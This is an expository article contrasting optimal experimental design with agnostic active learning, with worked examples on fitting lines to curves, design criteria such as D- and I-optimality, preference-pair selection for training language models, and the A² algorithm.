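# Optimal experimental design and agnostic active learning

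## The problem of choosing which points to label

Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics that studies where to take measurements so that a model fitted to them is as precise as the budget allows. Agnostic active learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies which of many unlabelled examples to label, without assuming that the model is correct. Both exist because inputs are often easy to collect, while measuring or labelling them often takes a lot of time or money. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. *Active Learning with Statistical Models* (Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan) notes that in industry a single training point may take days to gather and cost thousands of dollars.

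Settles notes that statisticians sometimes call all active learning "optimal experimental design", and Sugiyama (2006) treats the two terms as synonyms in *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression*. A paper's title is therefore not a reliable sign of which tradition it belongs to, and the two traditions have to be distinguished by their assumptions, aims and sources of data.

### Points, labels and model classes

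A point x is an input at which someone could take a measurement, such as a dose, an oven temperature, a document, or a patient's list of attributes. The label y is the response at that point, and obtaining it costs money. Two measurements at the same x can differ, so the theory uses the conditional distribution of y given x, which is the probability of each possible label at that point. Regression tries to learn the mean of this distribution, f(x). Each label is y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε is the label's deviation from the mean and has average zero and variance σ².

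A learner cannot consider every conceivable function, so it picks one from a model class, such as all straight lines α + βx. Least squares picks the member with the smallest sum of squared gaps between its predictions and the observed labels. The class is well-specified if it contains f, and misspecified if it does not. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) points out that misspecification is a property of the whole class, although people usually speak of a misspecified "model". If f is not a straight line, no choice of α and β will make the line equal f. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes the assumption of a well-specified model as "often broken", sometimes because the modeller simplified on purpose and sometimes because the necessary knowledge was missing.

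Even a misspecified class has a best member. The best-in-class error is the smallest expected error that any member attains, and the excess error of a predictor is its own expected error minus that figure. A learner can therefore aim for a small excess error without assuming that the class is correctly specified. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines agnostic learning as a setting in which points and labels may have any joint distribution, and the learner must do almost as well as the best member without knowing in advance which member that is. Much of this theory concerns classification with two possible labels, where the error is the probability of predicting the wrong one. For this case, *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) defines success as having, with high probability, an error of at most the best-in-class error plus a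 small ε (here a tolerance, not the noise). If the best-in-class error is zero, this reduces to the older and easier setting in which some member of the class accounts for every label.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows all of this. Points lie on the interval from −1 to 1, and the learner fits a straight line, scored by its average squared error over points drawn uniformly from the interval. The true function is f(x) = a + bx + cx². The class of straight lines is well-specified if c is zero and misspecified otherwise, and the size of c measures the degree of misspecification.

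Take the pure curve f(x) = x² and an arbitrary line α + βx. Under the uniform distribution x and x³ average 0, x² averages 1/3 and x⁴ averages 1/5, so the average squared gap between curve and line is

1/5 − 2α/3 + α² + β²/3.

Any nonzero slope increases the average squared gap, so the best β is 0. The remaining terms are smallest at α = 1/3, where they sum to 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. The best straight line for x² is therefore the constant 1/3, which is 2/3 below the curve at both ends of the interval and 1/3 above it in the middle. For the general curve, the best line is (a + c/3) + bx and the average squared gap is 4c²/45. If errors are measured against noisy labels instead of f itself, the best-in-class error rises to σ² + 4c²/45. The excess error is the same either way.

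If a line's intercept differs from the best line's by u and its slope differs by v, its excess error is u² + v²/3. Suppose the learner returns 0.5 + 0.3x when the truth is x². The intercept is off by 1/6 and the slope by 0.3, so the excess error is about 0.058, on top of the 0.089 that no line can avoid.

### Noise, bias and variance

The line that the learner returns depends on the labels it happened to receive, so a fair account of its error has to average over many imagined repetitions of the experiment. Write ŷ(x) for the prediction at x and E for that average. Cohn and colleagues use a standard identity that splits the expected squared error at x into three parts:

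σ² + (E[ŷ(x)] − f(x))² + E[(ŷ(x) − E[ŷ(x)])²].

The first part of the expected squared error is the noise, which no choice of points can reduce. The second is the squared bias, the square of the gap between the average prediction and the truth. The third is the variance, which measures how far a single prediction tends to stray from the average one. Cohn and colleagues assumed that the squared bias was negligible and looked for the points that minimise the variance alone, an approach they took from optimal experimental design.

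Whether the assumption is safe depends on what makes up the bias. Sugiyama splits the squared bias, averaged over the interval, into a constant C, the squared distance from the truth to the best member of the model class, and a term B, the squared distance from the best member to the average fit. In the straight-line example C is 4c²/45, and no data can change it, but B depends on where the measured points lie. Settles describes the bias as a property of the model class that stays the same whatever the data, which is true of C but not of B. The excess error is B + V, where V is the average variance.

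If the class is well specified, C is zero, and under a mild condition least squares makes B zero too, wherever the points are. For a misspecified class, Sugiyama distinguishes two cases. If the measured points are drawn at random from the same distribution as the test points, B vanishes as the sample grows. If they come from a different distribution, as they usually do when the learner chooses them, ordinary least squares can stay biased however many labels it gets.

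The total error equals B + V + C because the class is linear, so the product of the leftover curve c(x² − 1/3) and any straight line averages to zero over the interval. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows that for nonlinear classes a cross term remains, which raises the total error when the misfit and the estimation error point in the same direction and lowers it when they point in opposite directions.

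### Where the points come from

In passive learning, the learner doesn't choose which points to label. It gets a label for every point in a sample drawn independently at random from the same distribution as the test cases. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes an active learner as one that uses the labels it already has to decide which to request next, to try to reach the same error with fewer labels.

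Settles describes three possible sources of points to label. With a stream, unlabelled points arrive one at a time, and the learner must either request a label or discard the point. This suits devices with little memory. With a pool, the whole unlabelled collection is available at once, so the learner can rank the points before choosing. In one example, the pool is 2,000 newsgroup messages about either baseball or hockey. With 30 labels, a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.810 when it requested labels for the messages it was least certain about, and 0.730 when the messages were chosen at random. With synthesised queries, also called membership queries, the learner constructs a point itself and requests its label. For instance, it might request the position of a robot's hand at joint angles the arm has never been in.

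In the straight-line example, a learner that may synthesise queries can measure at exactly x = 1. A learner with a pool must settle for the largest x in it, and a learner that watches a stream must decide whether to label a point at x = 0.93 or wait for a larger x.

A wrong model class can also do more harm in active learning than in passive learning. Tang and colleagues observe that active methods use the model both to select the data and to fit the labels, so a wrong class can lead to a poorly chosen data set as well as a poor fit.

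### The contrast as three machine learning researchers drew it

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proposes an algorithm for active learning from a stream. The algorithm requests each label with a calculated probability and reweights the labels it gets to correct for the selection. In its discussion of related work, the full version of the paper includes one paragraph on experimental design, which the shorter 2009 conference version omits. That paragraph touches on four differences between experimental design and active learning.

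The first concerns the labels. They describe experimental design as assuming that the label's conditional distribution, given the point, belongs to a certain class. In the straight-line example, this means knowing that c is zero, so only a and b remain to be found. In their own work, they don't assume that the class can represent the ideal solution, so c could have any value, and the truth need not be a parabola either.

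The goal of design is also different: a least-squares estimator with low variance, whereas their algorithm is meant to find a predictor whose expected loss approaches the lowest in the class. That loss may be squared error, the share of wrong predictions or one of several other measures. They developed the theory for binary labels, while design, as they note, emphasises regression.

In optimal experimental design, the experimenter can also synthesise the queries, while an agnostic active learner can only choose them from a stream or pool it is given.

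They call repetition a "telling difference". Experimenters commonly measure the same point several times, which "would make no sense" in the setting of Beygelzimer and colleagues. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, gives an example in which eight blood samples are used to estimate four unknown constants that govern how a drug moves through the body. A conventional schedule takes the samples at eight different times. The optimal schedule takes two samples each at 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes, and it estimates the constants much more precisely. However, it leaves no way to test the model, because four distinct times are only just enough to fit four constants.

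Their list omits one other difference, when the points are chosen. In a correctly specified linear regression, the expected error does not depend on the unknown truth, as Sugiyama notes, so a designer can in principle choose all the points before seeing any labels. The learner of Beygelzimer and colleagues decides on each point based on the labels it has seen so far.

The items in each of the two typical packages do not have to go together. In *Hard-Margin Active Linear Regression*, Hazan and Karnin (2014) describe optimal design as choosing experiments from a given pool and assume that a true linear function underlies the data, so the model assumption does not require synthesised queries. Repetition does not require them either, since Hazan and Karnin's own method also selects from a pool and measures a few points many times. They count this as an advantage in medical trials, where testing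 a few volunteers thoroughly is more realistic than testing many lightly.

Other work keeps the methods of experimental design but drops the assumption that the model is correct. In *Pool-based Agnostic Experiment Design in Linear Regression*, Sugiyama and Nakajima choose a batch of points from a pool for a regression without making that assumption. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) treats agnostic classification as an experimental design problem and optimises a sampling distribution over the pool. Cohn and colleagues, by contrast, wrote as machine learning researchers and called their subject active learning, but they assumed away the bias, minimised variance and let the learner pick its own inputs, as in classical experimental design.

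Of the four, the assumption and the aim are the most closely linked. Minimising variance is a sound way to minimise excess error when B is zero or small, and the simplest way to guarantee this is to have a well-specified class. Without that guarantee, one can still minimise a variance but must also show in another way that B is small.

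## Why optimal design assumes a regression model

Optimal design assumes a well-specified linear class so that a designer can work out how precise an experiment will be, and look for the most precise one, before taking any measurements.

### From points to precision

Take the class of straight lines again, and suppose the truth really is a line, f(x) = a + bx. Write θ for the unknown pair (a, b) and u for the pair (1, x) that belongs to a point x, both as columns. Each label is then y = uᵀθ + ε, which is short for a + bx + ε. Pronzato gives the least-squares estimate from n labels as

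θ̂ = (Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ uᵢyᵢ,

where the sums run over the n measurements. Substituting uᵢᵀθ + εᵢ for each yᵢ gives

θ̂ = θ + (Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ uᵢεᵢ.

The estimate is the truth plus a weighted sum of the noise. This substitution uses the known form of the model and is valid only if f is a straight line. If f also had a curved part, the estimate would contain a second sum in addition to the noise, and more labels at the same points would not average it away.

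The noise has average zero at every point, so its weighted sum does too. The estimate is therefore unbiased wherever the points are.

The variance needs a further assumption, equal noise. If the noise values are independent and all have the same variance σ², then the variances and covariances of the two estimated parameters are the entries of σ²(Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹. Dividing the sum by n gives the information matrix

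M = (1/n) Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

and the variance of θ̂ becomes (σ²/n)M⁻¹. The prediction at any x, measured or not, has variance

(σ²/n) d(x), where d(x) = uᵀM⁻¹u.

M does not depend on the labels or on a and b. The noise variance scales the result by the same factor for every design, so the designer can rank designs without knowing it. The same formulas hold for any class that is linear in its parameters, such as quadratics, for which u is (1, x, x²). The number of parameters, p, is two for a line and three for a quadratic.

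A designer can handle unequal noise if they know how it varies. Pronzato shows that the best estimator then weights each squared gap by one over the noise variance at that point, and the same weights go into M. Unequal noise is more of a problem when its pattern is unknown, because the designer doesn't know which points are informative.

Pronzato illustrates the possible gain with eight objects and a two-pan balance whose readings have noise variance σ². Weighing each object alone takes eight readings and estimates each weight with variance σ². A better plan also takes eight readings but puts all eight objects on the balance every time, in a different arrangement over the two pans. Each estimate then has variance σ²/8, which would take 64 readings if the objects were weighed singly. With two objects, if one reading gives A + B and another gives A − B, half their sum estimates A and half their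 difference estimates B, each with variance σ²/2, because both readings are used to estimate each weight. Equal noise matters here too, and Pronzato notes that the gain would be smaller if the errors grew with the load on the balance.

Fixing the points in advance also prevents an error that can arise when earlier labels influence the choice of points. Pronzato describes an artificial straight-line experiment in which each new point depends on the noise in earlier labels. The least-squares slope converges to a wrong value, even though the model is correct and the number of labels grows without limit.

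### Half the measurements at each end

For a straight line, M depends on only two numbers, the average of the measured x and the average of their squares. Call the second m. If the points are symmetric around zero, the first is zero and

d(x) = 1 + x²/m.

In the prediction variance at x, (σ²/n)(1 + x²/m), the 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the centre, and x²/m comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the centre. The average of x² over the interval from −1 to 1 is 1/3, so the average prediction variance is (σ²/n)(1 + 1/(3m)).

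The designer wants m as large as possible. On this interval it can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if every measurement is at −1 or 1. Putting half the measurements at each end therefore gives an average variance of (4/3)σ²/n. Evenly spread points have m = 1/3 and give 2σ²/n, and a large random sample from the interval gives about the same. Sixty labels split between the ends therefore give the same average variance as ninety spread evenly. Since there is no bias, reaching a given excess error also takes one third fewer labels.

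Under the assumption, the points' distance from the centre matters, but spreading them out has no benefit of its own. Placing half the measurements at −0.577 and half at 0.577 gives the same two averages as spacing them evenly, and so the same M and the same variance for every prediction.

The saving depends on the noise variance being equal everywhere. If it were twice as large at the ends as elsewhere, the endpoint design would give (8/3)σ²/n, which is worse than spreading the points evenly.

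### Four criteria for a good design

M⁻¹ is a matrix, but a designer needs a single number to minimise. Several ways of reducing the matrix to a number are common, and most are named by a letter.

- **D-optimality** maximises the determinant of M. The region that contains θ with, say, 95% probability is an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to one over the square root of that determinant.
- **A-optimality** minimises the trace of M⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is proportional to the summed variances of the parameter estimates.
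- **G-optimality** minimises the largest d(x), and so the variance of the worst prediction in the region.
- **I-optimality** minimises the average of d(x) over the points where predictions are needed. This average equals the trace of HM⁻¹, where H is the average of uuᵀ over those points.

For a straight line, the endpoint design is best on all four criteria. Its determinant is 1 against 1/3 for even spreading, its trace is 2 against 4, its worst d(x) is 2 against 4, and its average d(x) is 4/3 against 2. For other classes the criteria can disagree, and the choice depends on the purpose of the experiment. I-optimality matches the excess error used so far, since both average over test points. An experimenter who wants the parameters themselves would prefer A- or D-optimality. The A-optimal design can change with the units, because measuring x in minutes instead of hours rescales one variance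 and not the other. The D-optimal design stays the same under any such change, which Pronzato gives as one reason for the popularity of D-optimality.

### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz equivalence theorem

In 1960 the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that D-optimality and G-optimality lead to the same designs. Their theorem treats a design as a set of points with weights that add up to one, where a weight is the share of measurements that a point receives. In Pronzato's statement, these three conditions are equivalent:

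1. the design maximises the determinant of M;
2. the design minimises the largest d(x);
3. the largest d(x) equals p, the number of parameters.

In such a design, d(x) also equals exactly p at every measured point.

At a D-optimal design, the largest value of d(x) is exactly p. No design can make it smaller, because the weighted average of d(x) over a design's own points is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is always p. If d(x) were above p at some point, moving a little weight to that point would increase the logarithm of the determinant at the rate d(x) − p, so the design would not be D-optimal.

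The theorem makes optimality easy to check, because a designer only has to plot d(x) and see whether it exceeds p anywhere. For the endpoint design, d(x) is 1 + x², which equals p = 2 at both ends and is lower in between, so no design for a straight line has a larger determinant or a smaller worst-case variance.

It also leads to a method for finding designs, which Valerii Fedorov and Henry Wynn developed in two versions. The designer starts from any design that can estimate all the parameters, finds the x with the largest d(x), shifts some weight there and repeats until the largest value is close to p. For a straight line, if the starting design is an even spread, d(x) is largest at the two ends, where it equals 4. Fedorov's formula for the step size moves a third of the weight to one end, say x = 1. The determinant rises from 1/3 to 4/9, and d(x) is then largest at x = −1, so the next step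 moves weight there. Each step puts measurements where the current prediction is least certain, and the designer can calculate it without any labels.

### Three points for a quadratic

For quadratics, the D-optimal design on the same interval puts a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1. Inverting its information matrix gives

d(x) = 3 − (9/2)x²(1 − x²).

The subtracted term is never negative on the interval and is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. The maximum of d(x) is therefore 3, which equals the number of parameters, so the design is optimal by the theorem.

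The criteria lead to different designs here. If a share w of the measurements is split equally between the two ends and the rest go to the middle, the average d(x) is 8/(15w(1 − w)), which is smallest at w = 1/2. The I-optimal design therefore puts a quarter of the measurements at each end and half in the middle. Its average prediction variance is lower than that of the equal-thirds design, but its variance at the ends is higher. The table gives both quantities in units of σ²/n.

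| Model class | Design | Average d(x) | Largest d(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | half at each end | 1.33 | 2 |
| Straight lines | evenly spread | 2 | 4 |
| Quadratics | a third each at −1, 0, 1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Quadratics | a quarter, a half, a quarter | 2.13 | 4 |
| Quadratics | evenly spread | 3 | 9 |

For the average prediction, equal thirds save 20% over even spreading and the I-optimal weights save 29%, both less than the saving for a line. For the worst prediction, the saving is larger than for a line, since equal thirds need only a third as many labels as even spreading.

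Optimal designs need few distinct points because M is made of averages. It has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, so by Carathéodory's theorem, a geometric result about averages, a design with at most p(p + 1)/2 + 1 points can reproduce the M of any other design. For D-optimal designs, Pronzato lowers this limit by one, to three points for a line and six for a quadratic, but the actual numbers are smaller. In the quadratic case, 3 − d(x) is a polynomial of degree four that is never negative on the interval and is zero at every measured point. A zero inside the interval counts twice because the curve touches the axis without crossing it. The polynomial has at most four zeros counted this way, so the design can have at most three points, the two ends and one interior point. Fewer than three points could not determine a quadratic, so the design has exactly three.

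With 300 labels, the designer therefore measures each of the three points 100 times. Another label at x = 0, where d(x) is 3, would increase the determinant more than one at x = 0.4, where d(x) is about 2.4.

If the weights don't split the budget into whole numbers, the designer has to round them. The theory in which the weights can be any fractions is usually called *approximate* design. Its optimisation problem is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. Finding the best whole-number allocation is harder. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a challenging combinatorial problem that efficient methods can only approximate.

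### Why practitioners accept the assumption

Assuming a regression model lets a measurement in one place improve predictions everywhere. Pronzato contrasts this with nonparametric methods, which do not fix the form of f. In those methods, a new measurement at x mainly improves predictions near x, so the experimenter has to cover the whole region. With a parametric model, the squared error of every prediction falls in proportion to 1/n, even when all n measurements are taken at two or three points. This is a strong reason to commit to a model when a single run takes days.

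The model often comes from science, and the experimenter wants to know its parameters. In Pronzato's blood-sampling example, one of the four unknown constants is the rate at which the body eliminates the drug. A doctor may want to know that rate, for instance to set a dose, and a curve that only predicts concentrations well would not be enough.

When a class of models does not contain the true function, the parameters of its best member depend on where the test points are. For example, the best straight line for x² has slope 0 if the test points are uniform between −1 and 1, but slope 1 if they are uniform between 0 and 1, so the slope is not a property of the thing under study. Doing almost as well as the best predictor in the class is therefore the wrong goal for someone who wants to measure a constant of nature, and it seems reasonable for them to assume a model and then test it.

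The designer can also get such a test with a modest number of extra labels. The endpoint design, like the optimal blood-sampling schedule, has only as many distinct points as parameters, so it can't reveal a misfit. Suppose instead that the designer plans to fit a line but puts a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1. The average variance rises from (4/3)σ²/n to (3/2)σ²/n, so the same precision takes 12.5% more labels. But the designer can now compare the average label at 0 with the mean of the average labels at the two ends. If the truth is a + bx + cx², the expected difference is c in size, and its variance is 4.5σ²/n. With 72 labels, a curvature of half the noise standard deviation would produce an expected difference of two standard errors. Repeated measurements at the same x also give a direct estimate of σ², since the labels there differ only by noise, whatever the true curve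 looks like. If the check fails, the designer already has the D-optimal design for a quadratic.

Pronzato also describes a procedure for an experimenter who is unsure which of two models is right. After each measurement, the experimenter fits both models and takes the next measurement where their predictions differ most. If one of the models is right, the new measurement should be close to its prediction and give evidence against the other. The procedure still assumes that one of the two models is correct.

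These checks only cover departures that the designer has thought of. The three-point test would miss a cubic term that vanishes at −1, 0 and 1, such as x − x³. Pronzato advocates optimal design, but he calls a known model structure an "extremely strong assumption" and warns that optimal designs tend to leave modelling errors undetected because they repeat measurements at the same points. He considers them delicate to use with models such as neural networks, which imitate a system's behaviour without describing its mechanism. The assumption is easiest to defend where a theory backs the model and the experimenter devotes part of the experiment to testing it.

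### When the best points depend on the answer

In a nonlinear model, the designer can no longer plan everything in advance. Suppose that a drug's concentration at time x is e^(−θx), where the rate θ is the only unknown, and that every measurement has noise variance σ². The information in a measurement is x²e^(−2θx)/σ², which depends on how strongly the predicted concentration responds to a change in θ. At very early times, all values of θ predict nearly the same concentration, and at very late times, hardly any drug is left. The best time to measure is x = 1/θ, so the designer would need to know θ to choose it, but θ is what the experiment is meant to find.

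A bad guess for θ can make the measurements much less informative. If the guess is half the true value, the designer measures at 2/θ and gets 54% of the attainable information. If the guess is a quarter of the true value, the designer gets only 4%, and the experiment needs about 25 times as many labels as the ideal one.

Here the Fisher information matrix replaces M, with the derivatives of the prediction with respect to each parameter in place of u. Pronzato points out that its inverse is only a large-sample approximation to the variance, and lists several ways to handle the matrix's dependence on θ. The designer can use a best guess of θ, which gives a *locally optimal* design, average the criterion over plausible values of θ, or optimise for the worst of them. The designer can also work in stages, using some labels to get a rough estimate of θ and then designing the rest of the experiment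 as if that estimate were correct.

Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, worked out how well two stages can do. Their learner has a pool of unlabelled points and a model that gives the probability of each label, up to an unknown θ. It fits θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed labels most probable. For a regression with normally distributed, equal noise, this is the same as least squares. The algorithm has four steps:

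1. Label a small random sample from the pool and compute a rough estimate θ₁.
2. Find the sampling distribution over the pool that minimises the trace of I_Γ(θ₁)⁻¹I_U(θ₁), where I_Γ is the average information under that distribution and I_U the average over the whole pool.
3. Mix in some uniform sampling, so that no direction in the parameter space goes unmeasured, and draw the second batch of points from the mixture.
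4. Label those points and fit θ again, using only the second batch.

The trace in step 2 is the nonlinear counterpart of I-optimality, with I_U in place of H. Chaudhuri and colleagues chose it because, for large samples, the excess error in log-likelihood is proportional to it. They prove that, up to lower-order terms, the algorithm's error matches a lower bound for methods that select points and then apply maximum likelihood, even those that use many rounds. One extra round of labelling is therefore enough. The first batch only has to make θ₁ accurate enough to give a rough estimate of the information at each point, and its share of the labels can shrink toward zero as the total grows.

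The result covers logistic regression and other generalised linear models, where the information at a point depends on x and θ but not on the label. For linear regression, the information doesn't depend on θ either, so the learner can skip the first stage, consistent with the derivation above.

"Lower-order terms" can still matter in practice. The share of uniform sampling in the second batch is one over the sixth root of the batch size, which is 32% for a batch of 1,000 and 10% for a batch of a million. The algorithm therefore approaches the optimal design slowly. The proof also assumes that some θ in the class generated the labels, and Chaudhuri and colleagues state that they do not address model mismatch.

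### Choosing which responses people should compare

Developers of language models now use optimal design to decide which responses people should compare. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model on these choices to score any response, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In this setting, a point x is a pair of responses, and its label is a person's choice.

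*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) sets out the usual reward model. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability q that a person prefers the first of two responses is 1/(1 + e^(−r)), where r is the first response's reward minus the second's. If z is the corresponding difference between their feature lists, then r = zᵀθ, and learning the reward is logistic regression on z. Each pair contributes q(1 − q)zzᵀ to the Fisher information.

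The responses in a good pair thus differ a lot in their features, and people are divided over which is better. The factor q(1 − q) is about 25 times smaller at q = 0.99 than at q = 0.5. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

Real reward models are neural networks, so they are not linear in their inputs. Shen and colleagues treated the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as fixed features while choosing pairs, then retrained the whole network after each batch of labels. They compared eight selection rules on two data sets with responses from three language models, and D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results. They suspect that it works because the reward is already close to linear in a large language model's features. The labels came from existing reward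 models instead of human annotators, so they may have fit the assumed model better than people's choices would.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, ran a test with 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. They again assume that the reward is linear in fixed features and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each trial, the learner had between 32 and 512 human labels and selected 256 to 1,024 further pairs for a language model to judge. Such judges are cheap but biased, so Du and colleagues enlarge the regression model with parameters for the judge's bias. Their design then selects pairs that are informative about human preferences after accounting for this bias.

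The main measure was regret, which is zero if the learned reward leads to the same choice of responses as a reference reward fitted to separate human votes. Averaged over 17 judges and 15 budgets, regret in units of 0.001 was 4.88 for random pairs, 2.45 for a D-optimal design and 1.99 for the new design. Choosing the pairs the current model was least certain about did much worse than random selection, at 13.42. Accuracy in predicting held-out human choices was 58.22% for random pairs, 58.19% for the D-optimal design and 58.27% for the new one, so the evidence that good design improves these predictions is weak.

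The extra parameters can also make the design worse. In some simulations, the learner had to infer the form of the judge's bias from past data. When those data were scarce, the new design did worse than a design that ignored the bias. It did better only when there were about twice as many past observations as new ones.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, tie the design more closely to the final language model. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. As in Chaudhuri and colleagues, their criterion is a trace of one information matrix times the inverse of another, and it depends on the unknown parameters. They skip the first stage and use the language model's parameters before preference training as the guess. They prove that this is close to optimal if preference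 training does not change the parameters much.

In a simulation where the assumed model was true, Han and colleagues' design reduced the shortfall from the best attainable language model by 4–44% compared with an earlier optimal design, and by 58–61% compared with a rival active learning method. It also beat an arbitrary selection of the same size on real preference data, with GPT-4.1 judging the resulting answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions, including a well-specified class, may hold only approximately for large language models.

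Even researchers who accept the Bradley-Terry model disagree about the criterion. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D- and G-optimality suit preference learning poorly, because both criteria are meant to narrow every confidence interval. If the goal is only to predict which response people prefer, a wide interval for r is harmless as long as it lies on one side of zero, so labels should go to the pairs whose intervals still include zero. In an example with k unrelated pairs, one has a small reward difference δ and the others have a difference of 1. Up to logarithmic factors, a method based on G-optimality needs on the order of k/δ² labels, while Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of k + 1/δ². With k = 100 and δ = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. Their method uses the labels received so far to choose the next pairs, but its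 confidence bound requires pairs chosen without regard to the labels. The version with a full guarantee therefore labels all its chosen pairs a second time at the end.

The assumed model may not fit human preferences well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that optimal designs in this area often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that the quality of these approximations has not been fully studied. There is also evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a single score, so the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A should add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that human votes from Chatbot Arena depart from this rule by more than sampling noise would explain. The model class is therefore misspecified for those votes, whichever features the designer chooses.

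## How agnostic active learning works without a model assumption

Human votes may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a developer can still look for the Bradley-Terry reward model that best predicts them. Researchers in agnostic active learning pursue this kind of goal. They treat a model class as a tool chosen because it is quick to fit or simple to use, and they guarantee only a small excess error over the best model in the class, however the labels arise.

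### The case for a promise without a model

Passive learning provides this guarantee without a model assumption. If a learner labels a random sample and picks the member of the class that makes the fewest errors on it, that predictor's error approaches the best-in-class error as the sample grows, provided the class is not too rich. This holds whatever the relation between points and labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues call this property consistency and say that people "take for granted" that passive learning has it. They point out that several early active learning algorithms lacked it. When no member of the class classified the data perfectly, these algorithms could settle permanently on a poor predictor, even with unlimited labels. Someone who used one of them to save money could end up worse off than with a random sample.

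The guarantee also doesn't require the user to know what causes the noise in the labels. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) mention three reasons why labels may contradict even the best predictor in a class: the class may not fit the target, the labels may be partly random, or an adversary may have interfered. These look alike to the learner, because each produces a label that differs from the prediction. Balcan and colleagues therefore wanted an algorithm that makes "no assumptions about the mechanism producing noise".

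Working without a model assumption is attractive for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. A program might separate 3s from 5s with a linear boundary in a space of 25 numerical features. Nobody believes that people's handwriting really follows such a boundary, and there is no accepted theory of handwriting to replace it. But some linear boundary makes the fewest mistakes, and finding it is a reasonable goal for a user who only wants the digits sorted.

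Agnostic active learning guarantees, with high probability, a classifier whose error is close to the lowest in the chosen class, so the error can still be high if every classifier in the class performs poorly. The guarantee applies only to future cases from the same distribution as the points the learner drew from.

### Where binary search goes wrong

Thresholds on a line are the simplest class that shows the difficulty. Points lie between 0 and 1, and a predictor with cut-off c labels points at or above c as +1 and points below it as −1. If some cut-off classifies every point correctly, binary search finds it quickly. The learner requests the label of the point nearest the middle, discards the half of the cut-offs it rules out, and repeats the process on the rest. Ten labels confine the cut-off to an interval of width 1/1024, while a passive learner would need on the order of a thousand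 labels for similar accuracy.

Now suppose that the points are uniform and that labels are +1 above 0.3 and −1 below it, except between 0.499 and 0.501, where they are −1. The best cut-off is still 0.3, with an error of 0.002. Binary search begins near 0.5, receives −1 and discards every cut-off below 0.5. All its later labels are consistent with a cut-off of 0.501, so it ends there, with an error of 0.199, about a hundred times the best attainable. More labels do not help, and neither would a second request near 0.5, since the label there really is −1.

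Active learners are prone to this because they search for the boundary between two classes, where labels are least reliable. Balcan and colleagues therefore describe most active learning strategies as "noise seeking".

If the class contains a perfect predictor, a single label that contradicts a predictor rules it out, no matter which point was labeled. In the agnostic case, a predictor can do badly on the points the learner chose and still be the best over the whole distribution. The cut-off at 0.3 gets the first requested label wrong but classifies 99.8% of all points correctly.

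### Eliminating predictors with error bounds

Balcan and colleagues introduced A² (for "agnostic active"), as far as they knew the first active learning algorithm with a guarantee under arbitrary noise. An earlier method dropped every predictor that a label contradicted. A² is a more cautious version that drops a predictor only when there is statistical evidence that another one is better.

At any moment, some predictors have survived and the rest are gone. The disagreement region is the set of points on which at least two survivors give different answers. If the surviving cut-offs run from 0.1 to 0.5, for instance, the region is the interval between those values, because every survivor gives −1 below it and +1 above it. A² works in rounds:

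1. Draw points at random, keep those in the disagreement region, and request their labels.
2. Use these labels to compute a lower and an upper bound on each survivor's error within the region.
3. Eliminate every predictor whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
4. Repeat with more labels until the region has lost at least half its probability, then start a new round with fresh labels from the smaller region.

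In the strip example, suppose the first batch of labels is large enough to put the bounds 0.1 above and 0.1 below each predictor's true error. The smallest upper bound is then 0.102, for the cut-off at 0.3. A² eliminates every cut-off whose true error is above 0.202, which leaves those between 0.1 and 0.504. The strip affects the bounds only slightly because it contains few of the randomly drawn points, and the best cut-off remains. The disagreement region now has probability 0.404, so the round ends and the learner stops requesting labels outside the region.

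It can ignore the other points because they do not help it compare the survivors. Let D be the probability that a random point falls in the disagreement region, e(h) the error of predictor h on points inside it, and f the error on points outside it. The total error of h is

D · e(h) + (1 − D) · f.

All survivors give the same answers outside the region, so f is the same for all of them, and only e(h) affects which one is best. The smaller D becomes, the less precisely the learner has to estimate e(h). With D = 0.404, it can compare total errors to within 0.01 by estimating errors inside the region to within about 0.025. A² stops when D times the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound is at most the tolerance ε, and returns the survivor with the smallest upper bound.

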